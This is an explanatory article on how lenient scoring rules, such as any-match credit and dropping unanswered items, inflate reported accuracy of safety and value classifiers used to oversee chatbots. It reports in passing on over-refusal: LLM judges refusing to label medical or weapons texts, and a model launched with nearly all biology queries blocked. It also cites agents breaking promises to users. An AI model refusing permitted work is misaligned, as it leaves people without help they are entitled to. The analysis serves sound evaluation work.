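# How lenient scoring conventions inflate the reported accuracy of safety and value classifiers

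## What goes into a reported accuracy figure?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, response or conversation as harmful or as breaking a stated policy, often with a category of harm such as fraud or self-harm. A value classifier identifies which human values or moral concerns a text expresses. Developers and researchers use both to oversee AI systems, since chatbots produce far more text than people could read. They usually summarize a classifier's performance in a single number, such as an accuracy of 92%.

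A reported accuracy figure depends partly on the classifier and partly on how it was scored. Scoring uses reference labels, which stand in for the right answers and usually come from people or other models. A scoring convention is a rule that turns the classifier's outputs and the reference labels into a reported figure. Two conventions often give different figures for the same outputs, in which case the one that gives the higher figure is called lenient and the other strict.

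### Four uses of a classifier

Blocking is the most visible use of classifiers. According to a support page from the AI company Anthropic, classifiers run on every request to its models Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system hands it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, a narrower classifier cut these handoffs by about 85% in the company's testing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the opposite failure, in which content got past the company's safeguards, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

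Teams also use classifiers to choose what people review. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that scores each request or response in 14 harm categories, so that a team can read the highest-scoring conversations in its logs first. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and the team mostly wants to know how much harm it will find in the hours it has. Ovalle and colleagues therefore measure, among other things, how many violations the classifier catches when it may flag at most 5% of safe items.

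A third use is grading other models. Developers give the model under test difficult prompts, and a second model, often a large language model (LLM) acting as a judge, labels each response as acceptable or not. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), automated graders rated a new version of GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the company's desired behaviour on more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. Any grader error directly affects such a figure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks LLM judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and reports that standard judges significantly overestimate how often adversarial attacks on a model succeed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which covers six judges and about 350 prompts, found that the judges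 did better on explicit harm such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Finally, researchers use classifiers to count how often something occurs. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used a model to list the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations, and found "helpfulness" in 23.4% of them. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and warns that even small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers for such rare events.

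Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a count, but one-sided mistakes distort it. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) found one-sided mistakes when 20 models chose which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values a short Russian text expressed. The models mistook universalism (concern for all people and nature) for benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) in 29.5% of cases and made the reverse mistake in 2.9%. Universalism was the right answer for 10% of the texts but made up only 5.8% of the models' valid answers.

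### The basic measures

Take the simplest case, in which a classifier either flags an item as harmful or does not. A true positive is a harmful item that it flags, and a false positive is a safe item that it flags. A true negative is a safe item that it leaves alone, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. If TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the number of each, then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all items that the classifier gets right;
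- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe items that the classifier flags;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, F1 is 33%, while an ordinary average would be 60%. F1 does not include true negatives, which is one reason to prefer it to accuracy when nearly everything in the sample is safe.

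Accuracy depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a category. If 1% of items are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error the same weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) expresses accuracy as 1 − 2R, where R is the expected loss per item when a false positive and a false negative each count as a loss of one half. Someone who ranks biology classifiers by accuracy therefore treats wrongly blocking a homework question and answering a request for help with a pathogen as equally bad. Anthropic's broad block at launch makes sense only if answering the pathogen request is far worse.

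Accuracy remains popular. Flores and colleagues used an LLM to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for such classifiers at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness). They seldom found proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its true probabilities.

Many classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a positive label. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A reported precision, recall or accuracy figure therefore holds only for the threshold used. When OpenAI found that severe content was going undetected, it tuned the thresholds, which changes all of these figures without changing the underlying scores.

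The counts also depend on how the evaluator defines a false positive. In its post on biology, Anthropic counts very low-risk requests as false positives even when they fall inside the safety margin it deliberately built in. A passage on cybersecurity in the Fable 5.1 system card says that the classifiers will still block some benign uses out of caution, but defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Under this definition, a harmless request that Anthropic means to block is not an error. Both definitions are defensible, but a reader cannot compare a false-positive rate under one with a rate under the other.

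### One label or several

When a classifier names categories, evaluators usually put its results in a confusion matrix, a table counting the items for each pair of true and predicted labels. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) derives the common measures from this table. Precision for a category is the share of the classifier's predictions of that category that are correct. Recall is the share of items truly in the category that the classifier assigns to it. These calculations are straightforward when every item has exactly one label, as in Chetvergov and colleagues' test, where each text has a single reference value.

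An item often has several labels. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) treats the detection of 19 values in political texts as 19 separate yes-or-no questions, and Iris Content Guard scores its 14 harm categories independently, so one request can count as both fraud and illegal activity. In GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples that Mo, Wen and colleagues assembled in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), 35.17% of the unsafe examples break the rules in more than one category.

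*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets an even harder task. It gives a model a conversation and a written policy, and asks for every rule the conversation violates. The policies have between 16 and 33 rules on average, depending on the level of difficulty, and the right answer usually contains five to seven of them. A model can easily find most of the violated rules but miss one, or add one that does not belong, so the evaluator has to decide how much credit to give a partly right answer.

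### From raw outputs to a headline number

An evaluator who starts with a file of raw outputs faces at least six choices before a headline number comes out. In roughly the order in which they arise, they are:

1. Which items to test on. OpenAI picks the conversations for its offline tests because they are hard, and cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Selection can also work in a classifier's favour. Ovalle and colleagues report results on public benchmarks in full and in a filtered version, which leaves out about 16% of the items because two other models agreed that the original label conflicted with Iris Content Guard's policy. A classifier that follows the policy would have lost marks on many of those items.

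2. Whose labels to treat as right. For GuardZoo, three LLMs from different companies labelled every sample. Mo and colleagues accepted the label where all three agreed, which settled 20,133 samples, and had people decide the other 12,327. An evaluator who had kept only the undisputed samples would probably have ended up with an easier test.

3. What counts as a match. The coarsest rule asks only whether the classifier told safe from unsafe. Under any-match credit, an answer is correct if at least one predicted label agrees with at least one reference label. Under exact match, the whole set of predicted labels has to equal the reference set. The level of detail matters a great deal here. On GuardZoo the open safety classifier Qwen3Guard-4B separated safe from unsafe with 77.0% accuracy, while its F1 for naming the right categories, averaged over the categories, came to 21.5%. The two figures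 measure different things, and part of the gap arose because the model had not learned GuardZoo's list of categories. After training on that list it reached 89.2% and 69.9%, so a gap of almost twenty points remained.

4. What to do with unanswered items, those on which the classifier abstained, refused or returned no readable label. Chetvergov and colleagues count them as wrong in what they call strict accuracy. Zhang and colleagues leave refusals out of their main measures and publish the refusal rate in a separate column. Two terms help here: coverage is the share of items with a usable answer, and selective accuracy is accuracy over those items alone.

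5. Where to set the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues report F1 at Iris Content Guard's default threshold of 0.5. For their comparison under the 5% limit, they chose a separate threshold for each model on the benchmark itself. They advise users to choose their own on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false-positive rates on live data may differ.

6. How to average over categories. A macro average gives every category the same weight and a weighted average gives common categories more, so a classifier that fails on a rare harm can look poor under one and good under the other. Opitz found that papers often choose a measure with little argument beyond a remark that the labels are imbalanced.

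The choices interact. For example, an evaluator who drops unanswered items in effect shrinks the test set used in every later step.

No setting of these choices suits every purpose, and "lenient" describes a convention without implying bad faith. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the word in this neutral sense when it had human judges assess the answers of question-answering systems. NIST's *QA Judgments* lists two scorings of those assessments. An answer that was not supported by the document it came from counted as wrong under the "strict" scoring and as correct under the "lenient" one. Someone who only wanted the answer could rely on the lenient score, but someone who had to cite the document needed the strict one.

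### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a safety classifier reads 1,000 conversations, each with exactly one reference label: safe, fraud, self-harm or weapons. For each conversation, the classifier returns one of these labels or gives no usable answer.

| Reference label | Predicted safe | Predicted fraud | Predicted self-harm | Predicted weapons | Unanswered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
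| Safe | 720 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 800 |
| Fraud | 15 | 120 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 150 |
| Self-harm | 6 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
| Weapons | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 742 | 172 | 35 | 2 | 49 | 1,000 |

Under lenient scoring, the evaluator accepts any harm label on a harmful conversation and drops the 49 unanswered conversations. The classifier then gets 720 safe, 125 fraud, 28 self-harm and 6 weapons conversations right, for a total of 879 out of 951, or 92.4%. Under strict scoring, the evaluator requires the correct category and counts unanswered conversations as wrong. Only the 720, 120, 20 and 2 conversations on the table's diagonal then count as correct, for a total of 862 out of 1,000, or 86.2%.

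Six points of accuracy is the difference between 72 errors and 138, nearly twice as many, even though the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases.

Neither figure shows how well the classifier handles weapons conversations. It labelled two of the ten correctly, a recall of 20%, but the category is so small that labelling all ten correctly would have raised the strict figure only to 87.0%. How much this matters depends on the use. An operator who blocks every conversation with a harm label would still stop the four weapons conversations labelled as fraud. The one labelled safe would get through, as would the three unanswered ones unless the system blocks by default. Specialists who review only the conversations labelled "weapons" would see two of the ten. A researcher who counted labels would report weapons in 0.2% of conversations when the true share is 1%, and fraud in 17.2% when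 the true share is 15%.

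## How much does credit for any matching label add?

In the worked example, the lenient evaluator accepted any harm label on a harmful conversation, so a weapons conversation labelled as fraud counted as a success. This rule alone adds 17 successes per 1,000 conversations, or 1.7 points of accuracy. The effect looks small because 800 of the conversations are safe and have no harm category to get wrong. On the 200 harmful ones, recall is 79.5% if any harm label counts and 71.0% if only the correct one does.

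Published tests often show wider gaps, especially when they allow several labels or several guesses. Part of such a gap is luck, because a classifier that names more labels is more likely to get one right by accident.

### From exact match to any match

Let R be the set of reference labels for an item and P the set of labels the classifier predicts. Vertical bars stand for the number of labels in a set.

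- Exact match gives 1 if P = R, and 0 otherwise.
- The Jaccard score is |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|, the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either.
- The Dice score is 2|P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|), which is the same as F1 computed on that one item.
- Any-match credit gives 1 if P and R share at least one label, and 0 otherwise.

For a given item, each score on this list is at least as high as the one above it. Top-k credit is for classifiers that rank their guesses, and gives 1 if the reference label is among the first k. When an item has a single reference label, top-k credit is the same as any-match credit on the first k guesses.

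A sentence from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* shows how much agreement scores can depend on the matching rule. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three people labeled the novel's emotions, choosing up to three of eight standard emotions per sentence. In this sentence, the fisherman tells himself to chew a raw fish well. One annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation, in that order. Another chose anger and anticipation, and wrote in "determination". On the eight standard emotions, the two fail exact match and disagree about the first label. Their Jaccard score is 0.67, their Dice score is 0.80, and they agree fully under any-match. Most readers would probably say that the annotators largely agreed, so the strict rules are more misleading here.

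Researchers who extract names and events from text have faced the same choice since the early 1990s. According to *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a 1993 evaluation framework had separate categories for partly right answers, a series of competitions then made exact match the standard, and a 2013 evaluation counted any overlap between two passages as a partial match. The 2026 study compares passages that an LLM judge marked in AI-written stories with passages that people marked. It rejects the any-overlap rule, which works only if the two sets of passages are similar in length, and requires the shared words to make up more than half of the shorter passage. This excludes passages that barely overlap but still credits a judge that marks whole paragraphs, because a short reference passage then lies entirely inside the marked text.

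### How often does a guess succeed?

Suppose there are L possible labels, m of them are in the reference set, and a classifier names k different labels at random. It could name C(L, k) different sets, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from L. Of these, C(L − m, k) avoid every reference label. The chance of at least one match is therefore

1 − C(L − m, k) / C(L, k).

If one of ten labels is right, three different labels picked at random have a 1 − 84/120, or 30%, chance of including it. With 14 labels, two of them right, the chance of including at least one right label in three guesses is 1 − 220/364, or about 40%.

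| Labels available | Labels in the reference | 1 guess | 2 guesses | 3 guesses | 6 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 14 | 2 | 14.3% | 27.5% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 6 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 78.6% | 97.4% |

The last row resembles the easier policies in SafePyramid, with a conversation that breaks six of 16 rules. Six random guesses would nearly always include at least one of the broken rules. Even with 33 rules, the chance would be 73%. An any-match score on such a test would therefore be almost useless for telling a good classifier from random guessing. Exact match is much harder to achieve by luck. With 14 labels and two in the reference, a classifier that knew to name exactly two would have a 1 in 91 chance of guessing both correctly.

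The usual remedy is to rescale the result:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here "expected" is the agreement that guessing would produce. A value of 0 means agreement no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa and several related statistics have this form.

Correcting for chance can erase the apparent benefit of a lenient rule. Two of Ohman and Koufakou's annotators agreed on the main emotion for 42% of sentences and shared at least one emotion for 62%. Each gave about two labels per sentence. If both had picked two of the eight emotions at random, they would have shared at least one 46% of the time, or closer to 40% after allowing for sentences with fewer or more labels. A random main emotion would match 12.5% of the time. After correction, the 42% becomes about 34% and the 62% becomes 29% to 37%, so by this rough estimate, chance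 explains nearly all of the twenty-point gain.

Uniform guessing is the simplest baseline but rarely the fairest, because annotators and classifiers use some labels much more than others. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), Essential AI's paper on its large set of labelled web documents, uses a fairer baseline. It compares two models that may each give a document up to two labels, and counts them as agreeing if they share at least one. The baseline applies this any-match rule to imaginary annotators who label at random but give as many labels as the real ones and use each label as often. Correcting the agreement figure against this baseline therefore accounts for the rule's leniency.

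The choice of baseline can greatly change an agreement score that is corrected for chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives a worked example in which three annotators sort four news sentences into 31 types of bias. When the annotators are compared in pairs on each sentence, their label sets are identical in 3 of 12 comparisons and overlap in 8. Menzner and Leidner instead use Hamming agreement, the share of all 31 yes-or-no decisions on which two annotators agree. It is 91.4%, mostly because the annotators agree about the many types of bias that are absent. Correcting it with a baseline that uses how often the annotators chose each label lowers the score to 0.232, whereas Gwet's AC1, which uses another well-known baseline, gives 0.903. Four sentences are too few to show how reliable the annotators were, but the example shows that a corrected score is hard to interpret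 without knowing the baseline. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the baseline in advance.

Hamming agreement also depends on the length of the label list. Twenty of the 31 types were never used, and removing them lowers raw agreement from 91.4% to 75.8%. A developer could raise a safety classifier's Hamming agreement just by adding harm categories that almost never occur.

The same issue affects the detection of values. For *STONIC* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of Schwartz's values was present in a set of responses. They agreed on 73.8% of these judgements, but chance alone would have produced about 55%, and agreement corrected for chance is 0.415. The correction can also make results on a strict measure look better. In *Auto-Features* (2026), which concerns the labelling of car features, pairs of people gave identical sets of labels only 52.5% of the time, but their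 kappa was 0.641. Identical sets are so unlikely by chance that even a middling rate of them can be good evidence of agreement.

### Three guesses at ten values

Top-k credit is tempting for value classifiers because neighbouring values overlap. Chetvergov and colleagues had models identify the value expressed in a short Russian text, and their test makes it possible to examine closely how much top-k credit adds.

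The test has 1,000 texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. A text was included only if two language models agreed on its value, which became its reference label. Two people then labelled each text independently. They were given definitions and examples of the ten values and had to choose exactly one value for each text.

Chetvergov and colleagues report three figures for how often these people agreed with the reference labels. At least one person chose the reference label on 95.0% of the texts, both did on 61.1%, and 78.1% of the individual judgements matched it. All three figures come from the same 2,000 judgements. Both people agreed with the reference on 611 texts, one did on 339, and neither did on 50. That makes 2 × 611 + 339 = 1,561 matching judgements, or 78.05% of the total.

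With two annotators, the third figure is always the average of the first two. If b is the share of texts where both annotators agree with the reference and e is the share where exactly one does, then "at least one" is b + e and "both" is b. When only one annotator agrees, half of that text's judgements agree, so the overall share of agreeing judgements is b + e/2, the average of b and b + e.

The 95.0% figure counts a text as correct if any annotator matched the reference, so it would rise with more annotators. If two people each agreed with the reference 78.1% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would agree on 95.2% of texts and both on 61.0%, almost exactly the observed figures. A third such person would raise the first figure to about 99% without any improvement in labelling. The 78.1% agreement rate would not rise just because annotators were added. Corrected for the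 10% that guessing would achieve, it becomes 75.6%, which matches the kappa of 0.756 that Chetvergov and colleagues report.

The models had to name three values in order of fit. Pooled over the 20 models in the main analysis, the first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was somewhere among the three 89.2% of the time. Guessing would achieve 10% and 30%:

| | Observed | Expected from guessing | Corrected |
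|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 68.3% | 10% | 64.8% |
| Any of three | 89.2% | 30% | 84.6% |

The gap barely shrinks, from 20.9 points to 19.8, so this case looks quite different from that of the Hemingway annotators. When the models' first choice was wrong, their second and third guesses included the right value 67.7% of the time. Two random picks from the nine remaining values would have included it 22% of the time, adding about seven points to the first-choice score. Roughly two thirds of the 21-point gain therefore reflects the models' ability to identify the right value.

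The models' choices were often close to the right value. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side. When a model's first choice was next to the right value on the circle, the right value appeared in second or third place 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for more distant mistakes. Merging the ten values into four broad groups and requiring only the right group gives an accuracy of 82.0%. This is also a form of lenient credit and needs correcting for chance, because a random choice among the ten values lands in the right group 26% of the time. The corrected figure is 75.7%.

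It is harder to decide how much credit a second-place answer deserves. Each annotator had to pick one value, so the test cannot distinguish a text that expresses two values from one the model misread. Chetvergov and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. The human disagreement suggests that many texts have more than one reasonable reading. But first-choice accuracy hardly improved, to 70.6%, on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference label. It would probably have risen more if ambiguity explained most of the models' mistakes.

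It is also easy to compare people and models under different rules by accident. The models' 68.3% should be compared with the people's 78.1%, because both scores count one answer per text, with one chance to be right. Comparing it with the 95.0% makes the models look poor. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 85.9%, so it agreed with the reference labels more often than the average person did. Two other models chose those labels, so this may partly show that models resemble one another.

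### Harm caught under the wrong name

Ovalle and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for safety classifiers. They tested Iris Content Guard on their own dataset of 3,195 user requests, 1,479 of them harmful, and 4,338 assistant responses, 1,040 of them harmful. The requests fall into four levels, from clearly harmless through two kinds of grey area to clearly harmful, and the researchers treat the first two levels as safe and the last two as harmful. To get both safe and harmful responses, they used ordinary models and models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Three LLM judges labelled each response by majority vote. Every item has one harm category, and all the conversations are in English.

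Under the looser rule, Iris catches a harmful item if any of its 14 category scores passes the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues set this threshold so that Iris would flag at most 5% of safe items. Under the tighter rule, the score for the item's labelled category has to pass.

| Harmful items | Any category | Labelled category |
|---|---|---|
| All requests (1,479) | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| Sexual content requests (96) | 86.5% | 74.0% |
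| Illegal activities requests (110) | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| Grooming and coercive control requests (120) | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| Biological weapons requests (130) | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| All responses (1,040) | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Iris rarely flags a harmful request only under the wrong category. The looser rule counts 48 more requests as caught, and almost half of these come from two categories, sexual content and illegal activities. Ovalle and colleagues point out that these overlap with categories such as sex crimes and fraud. Because each item has only one reference label, a request for help with an illegal scam may count as a miss if it is labelled "illegal activities" and Iris flags it as "fraud". Some of the gap is therefore probably due to flaws in the reference labels. The tighter rule is still fairly lenient, because it doesn't penalise Iris for flagging other categories too. An exact match would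 require all 14 decisions to be right.

Mo and colleagues have another way to separate detecting unsafe items from naming their categories. On GuardZoo, they compute the F1 for categories only on items that are actually unsafe. If a classifier labels a safe prompt as fraud, its safe-or-unsafe score falls but its category score doesn't, so a reader needs both.

The gap can be far wider when a model has to read the rules from a prompt. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, wrote nine policies for a technology company and 225 user requests, each of which breaks one policy or none. A model gets credit for a forbidden request only if it identifies the policy that the request breaks. The open model gpt-oss-120B, given all nine policies at once, flagged 92% of the forbidden requests but identified the right policy for 56%. Its accuracy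 over all the requests was 55.1%, and would have been 72.0% if flagging a forbidden request for any reason had earned credit.

One result from the same study shows how easy the looser rule can be to satisfy. When Llama 3.1 8B considered each policy in a separate prompt, it flagged all 225 requests but never correctly identified the violated policy. Its accuracy was therefore 0%, even though its recall for forbidden requests in general was 100%.

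When a classifier reviews an agent's work, it also has to find the step where a violation happened. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave models records of AI agents at work, averaging 24 steps, and asked which steps were risky and why. A predicted step counts as a match if it falls within three steps of one that is actually risky. This is generous, since up to seven steps would match a single risky step, and a random pick from 24 steps would be right up to 29% of the time. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, had an F1 of 58.2% in the most detailed version of the task. When it also had to name the right one of 12 failure types, its F1 fell to 36.1%. Trained human evaluators fell from 89.6% to 73.2%. Their drop suggests that some of the types are hard to tell apart, but that explains only part of the model's larger drop.

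### Getting every policy right at once

Exact-match scoring can instead make a useful classifier look like a failure. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models that label content according to a policy supplied by the user. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3%.

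On a public set of moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022, the same model had an F1 of 82.9%, 37 points above its exact-match score on the internal test. Nobody can tell from these two scores how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule, because the tests also use different texts, policies and measures. For example, a correct "no violation" raises a model's score on the internal test but does not count towards F1.

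The rule could account for a difference of this size. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on each policy, and its errors on different policies are independent, it gets all of seven policies right 48% of the time (0.9⁷). OpenAI does not state how many policies the test included. Under the same assumption, a score of 46.3% would correspond to an accuracy of 86% per policy if there were five policies and 93% if there were ten. Errors tend to cluster on difficult texts, so a classifier with a given accuracy per policy will usually score higher on exact match than this calculation implies.

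Exact match also magnifies differences between models. On the internal test, OpenAI's larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, while gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built from, scored 32.5%. On the 2022 examples, gpt-oss-120b was only 2.5 points behind. With ten policies and independent errors, raising accuracy on each policy from 89.4% to 92.6% would produce the whole gap of almost 14 points on the internal test. This makes exact match useful for ranking strong classifiers, as long as readers do not take 46.3% to mean that the model is wrong about most policies.

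### When is any match enough?

Any-match credit is the right measure when every label leads to the same action. For the operator in the worked example who blocks on any harm label, the correct recall is therefore 79.5%. Any-match credit also suits a team that sends everything flagged to one queue of reviewers. Requiring the right category would understate how well the classifier serves both.

The specific label matters when different labels lead to different actions. In the worked example, an operator might show a helpline to people at risk of self-harm and suspend the accounts of fraudsters. The classifier gives some harm label to 28 of the 40 self-harm conversations, or 70%, but labels eight of them "fraud". Only half of the people at risk would see the helpline, and eight would have their accounts suspended. Cisneros-Velarde makes a milder version of this argument for company policies,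 saying that a user who learns which policy a request broke can fix the request, and that an automatic correction needs the same information.

Credit for any match only partly suits some uses. In *HOLDING AGENTS ACCOUNTABLE WITH VERIFIABLE AGENT INSURANCE*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that providers of AI agents set aside money to compensate users when an agent breaks a stated promise. They count a run that contains violations as detected if their system finds at least one, and report a detection rate of 63.6%, or 79.8% when the agents keep better records. This is a suitable way to measure how often a wronged user could claim anything at all. But each promise has its own payout, and a user has to say which promise the agent broke. A run with three broken promises, only one of them detected, would therefore count as a full success but leave the user undercompensated.

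Any-match credit also makes sense because several labels may be defensible. A text about a grandmother who keeps up a village custom might express both tradition and benevolence, and an evaluator who accepts only one of them is measuring agreement with their own preference. To allow for this, annotators should record every value they consider defensible, and the classifier should get credit if its single answer is among them. Accepting any of several predictions is much more lenient, because the classifier can then raise its score by listing more labels, with no penalty for wrong ones.

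Even a well-founded any-match score doesn't show how accurately a model would count values across a set of texts. In Chetvergov and colleagues' test, the top-three score was 89.2%, so the right value was usually among the models' three guesses. But a count needs one label per text, and the models' first choices were biased. They overstated the values that Schwartz groups under openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated those under conservation, such as tradition and security, by 3.0 points.

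## What happens when unanswered items are dropped?

Matching rules can only score items that have an answer. In the worked example, the classifier gave no usable answer for 49 of the 1,000 conversations. Counting these as wrong gives an accuracy of 86.2%, while dropping them gives 90.6% (862 of 951) for the same outputs. Recall of harm, counting any harm label as correct, rises even more, from 79.5% to 87.8%, because the classifier answered only 90.5% of the harmful conversations, compared with 96.3% of the safe ones.

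### Why answers go missing

An item usually goes unanswered for one of four reasons:

- The classifier abstains. Its developers have set it up to decline when its confidence is low or it has too little evidence, so that someone else can decide.
- The judging model refuses. An LLM used as a classifier has safety training of its own, and may decline to label a text about weapons or disease.
- A filter blocks the call. Many providers run separate filters that can stop a request before the model reads it, or a reply before it reaches the evaluator.
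- The output is unreadable. The model replies, but the evaluator's software cannot turn the reply into a label, for example because it is an essay instead of a single word.

An evaluator who counts refusals as formatting failures can badly misjudge why a classifier gave no verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether 25 LLM judges give the same verdict when a question is reworded. In one of its four tasks, the judge chooses which of two passages better answers a medical query. Of 1,000 calls on this task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 and gave an unreadable answer to 168, which left 583 verdicts. Software that treated refusals as badly formatted answers would have reported a formatting failure rate of 41.7%. The actual rate, over the 751 calls not refused, was 22.4%. Refusals are easy to overlook because each provider marks them with a different code, and software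 that recognises only one provider's code will miss all refusals by other providers' models.

Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable answer as a disagreement between the two wordings, since the model did complete a response. They remove refused calls, because a refusal contains no verdict to compare. Treating refusal as a label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would then score as perfectly consistent. These rules are reasonable for measuring consistency, but the distinction between unreadable and refused answers matters less to an operator, who gets no label in either case. They also propose a stricter figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

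The rate of unreadable answers depends partly on how the evaluator words the prompt. Sonnet's rate was 32.7% under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, and two of the five wordings for this task did not insist on a one-word answer. If unreadable answers are counted as wrong, the accuracy score therefore reflects the prompt's wording as well as the model's performance.

Calls blocked by a filter are the hardest to interpret. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how often 19 models refuse questions about protein design, and it records a blocked call as a refusal. That makes sense because the test is about what a researcher would experience using each service. In a test of a safety classifier, the filter has in effect flagged the text, but counting this as a success would credit the classifier with the filter's work. Purely technical failures are a smaller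 worry. *RefusalBench* lost six of 13,395 trials to timeouts, with no sign of a pattern, and dropping those is harmless.

A judge can also mark an answer as missing when the response contains one. In a side test of different system prompts, Weidener and colleagues had three LLM judges label the responses. One judge, Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of 2,298 responses "non-responsive", a label meant for replies that are off-topic, cut off or empty. The other two judges used it for 17.3% and 10.5%. When the researchers looked at the affected responses, they found long technical answers. If all three judges disagreed, the researchers used the most restrictive label, and "non-responsive" ranked as the most restrictive, so the faulty judge could decide some cases alone.

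The researchers left responses labelled non-responsive out of the refusal rates for the side test, and published the figures that include them in a separate file. Their main test used a different panel, which labelled only 1.3% of responses non-responsive. Counting those as refusals raises the overall refusal rate from 30.2% to 31.5%, so the choice makes little difference in the main test.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and bounds

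Coverage is the share of items answered, and selective accuracy is the accuracy over those items. Their product is the share of all items answered correctly, which is the accuracy when unanswered items count as wrong. In the worked example, coverage is 95.1% and selective accuracy is 90.6%, so the product is 86.2%. A high selective accuracy means little without the coverage, because a classifier that answers only the easiest 10% of items and gets 99% of those right has correctly labelled 9.9% of the test.

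*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) uses the product of accuracy and coverage as an overall score for LLMs that check the labels on customer-support requests. But the paper's printed formula for accuracy divides by all items, so multiplying by coverage would penalise each missing answer twice and turn the 86.2% in the worked example into 82.0%. The product is correct only when accuracy is calculated on answered items alone.

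We don't know how the classifier would have labelled the unanswered items, but its accuracy across all items must be between c × s, if it would have got them all wrong, and c × s + (1 − c), if it would have got them all right. In the worked example, these bounds are 86.2% and 91.1%. The difference between them is always 1 − c, the share of unanswered items.

Selective accuracy always lies between the bounds, and for a good classifier it lies close to the upper one. It exceeds the lower bound, c × s, by s × (1 − c), which is a fraction s of the whole interval. In the worked example, 90.6% is therefore 90.6% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one. Dropping unanswered items amounts to assuming that the classifier would have been right on them as often as on the rest.

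The interval can easily be wide enough to change a ranking. Suppose a rival classifier answers all 1,000 conversations and gets 89% right. It ranks below the first classifier if the evaluator drops unanswered items, and above it if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

### Are the missing items like the rest?

The assumption behind dropping would be fair if the unanswered items were a random sample of the test. They seldom are. In the worked example, 20% of all conversations are harmful, but 19 of the 49 unanswered ones are, or 39%. The pattern is stronger still within the harmful categories. The last three columns give recall of harm, accepting any harm label:

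| Category | Coverage | Unanswered counted as missed | Unanswered dropped | Unanswered counted as caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (150) | 93.3% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Self-harm (40) | 85.0% | 70.0% | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| Weapons (10) | 70.0% | 60.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| All harmful (200) | 90.5% | 79.5% | 87.8% | 89.0% |

The classifier scores worst on weapons if unanswered conversations count as missed, but better on weapons than on self-harm if they are dropped, because it left so many weapons conversations unanswered. Ten conversations are far too few to show how good the classifier is, but the same reversal could happen in a test of any size.

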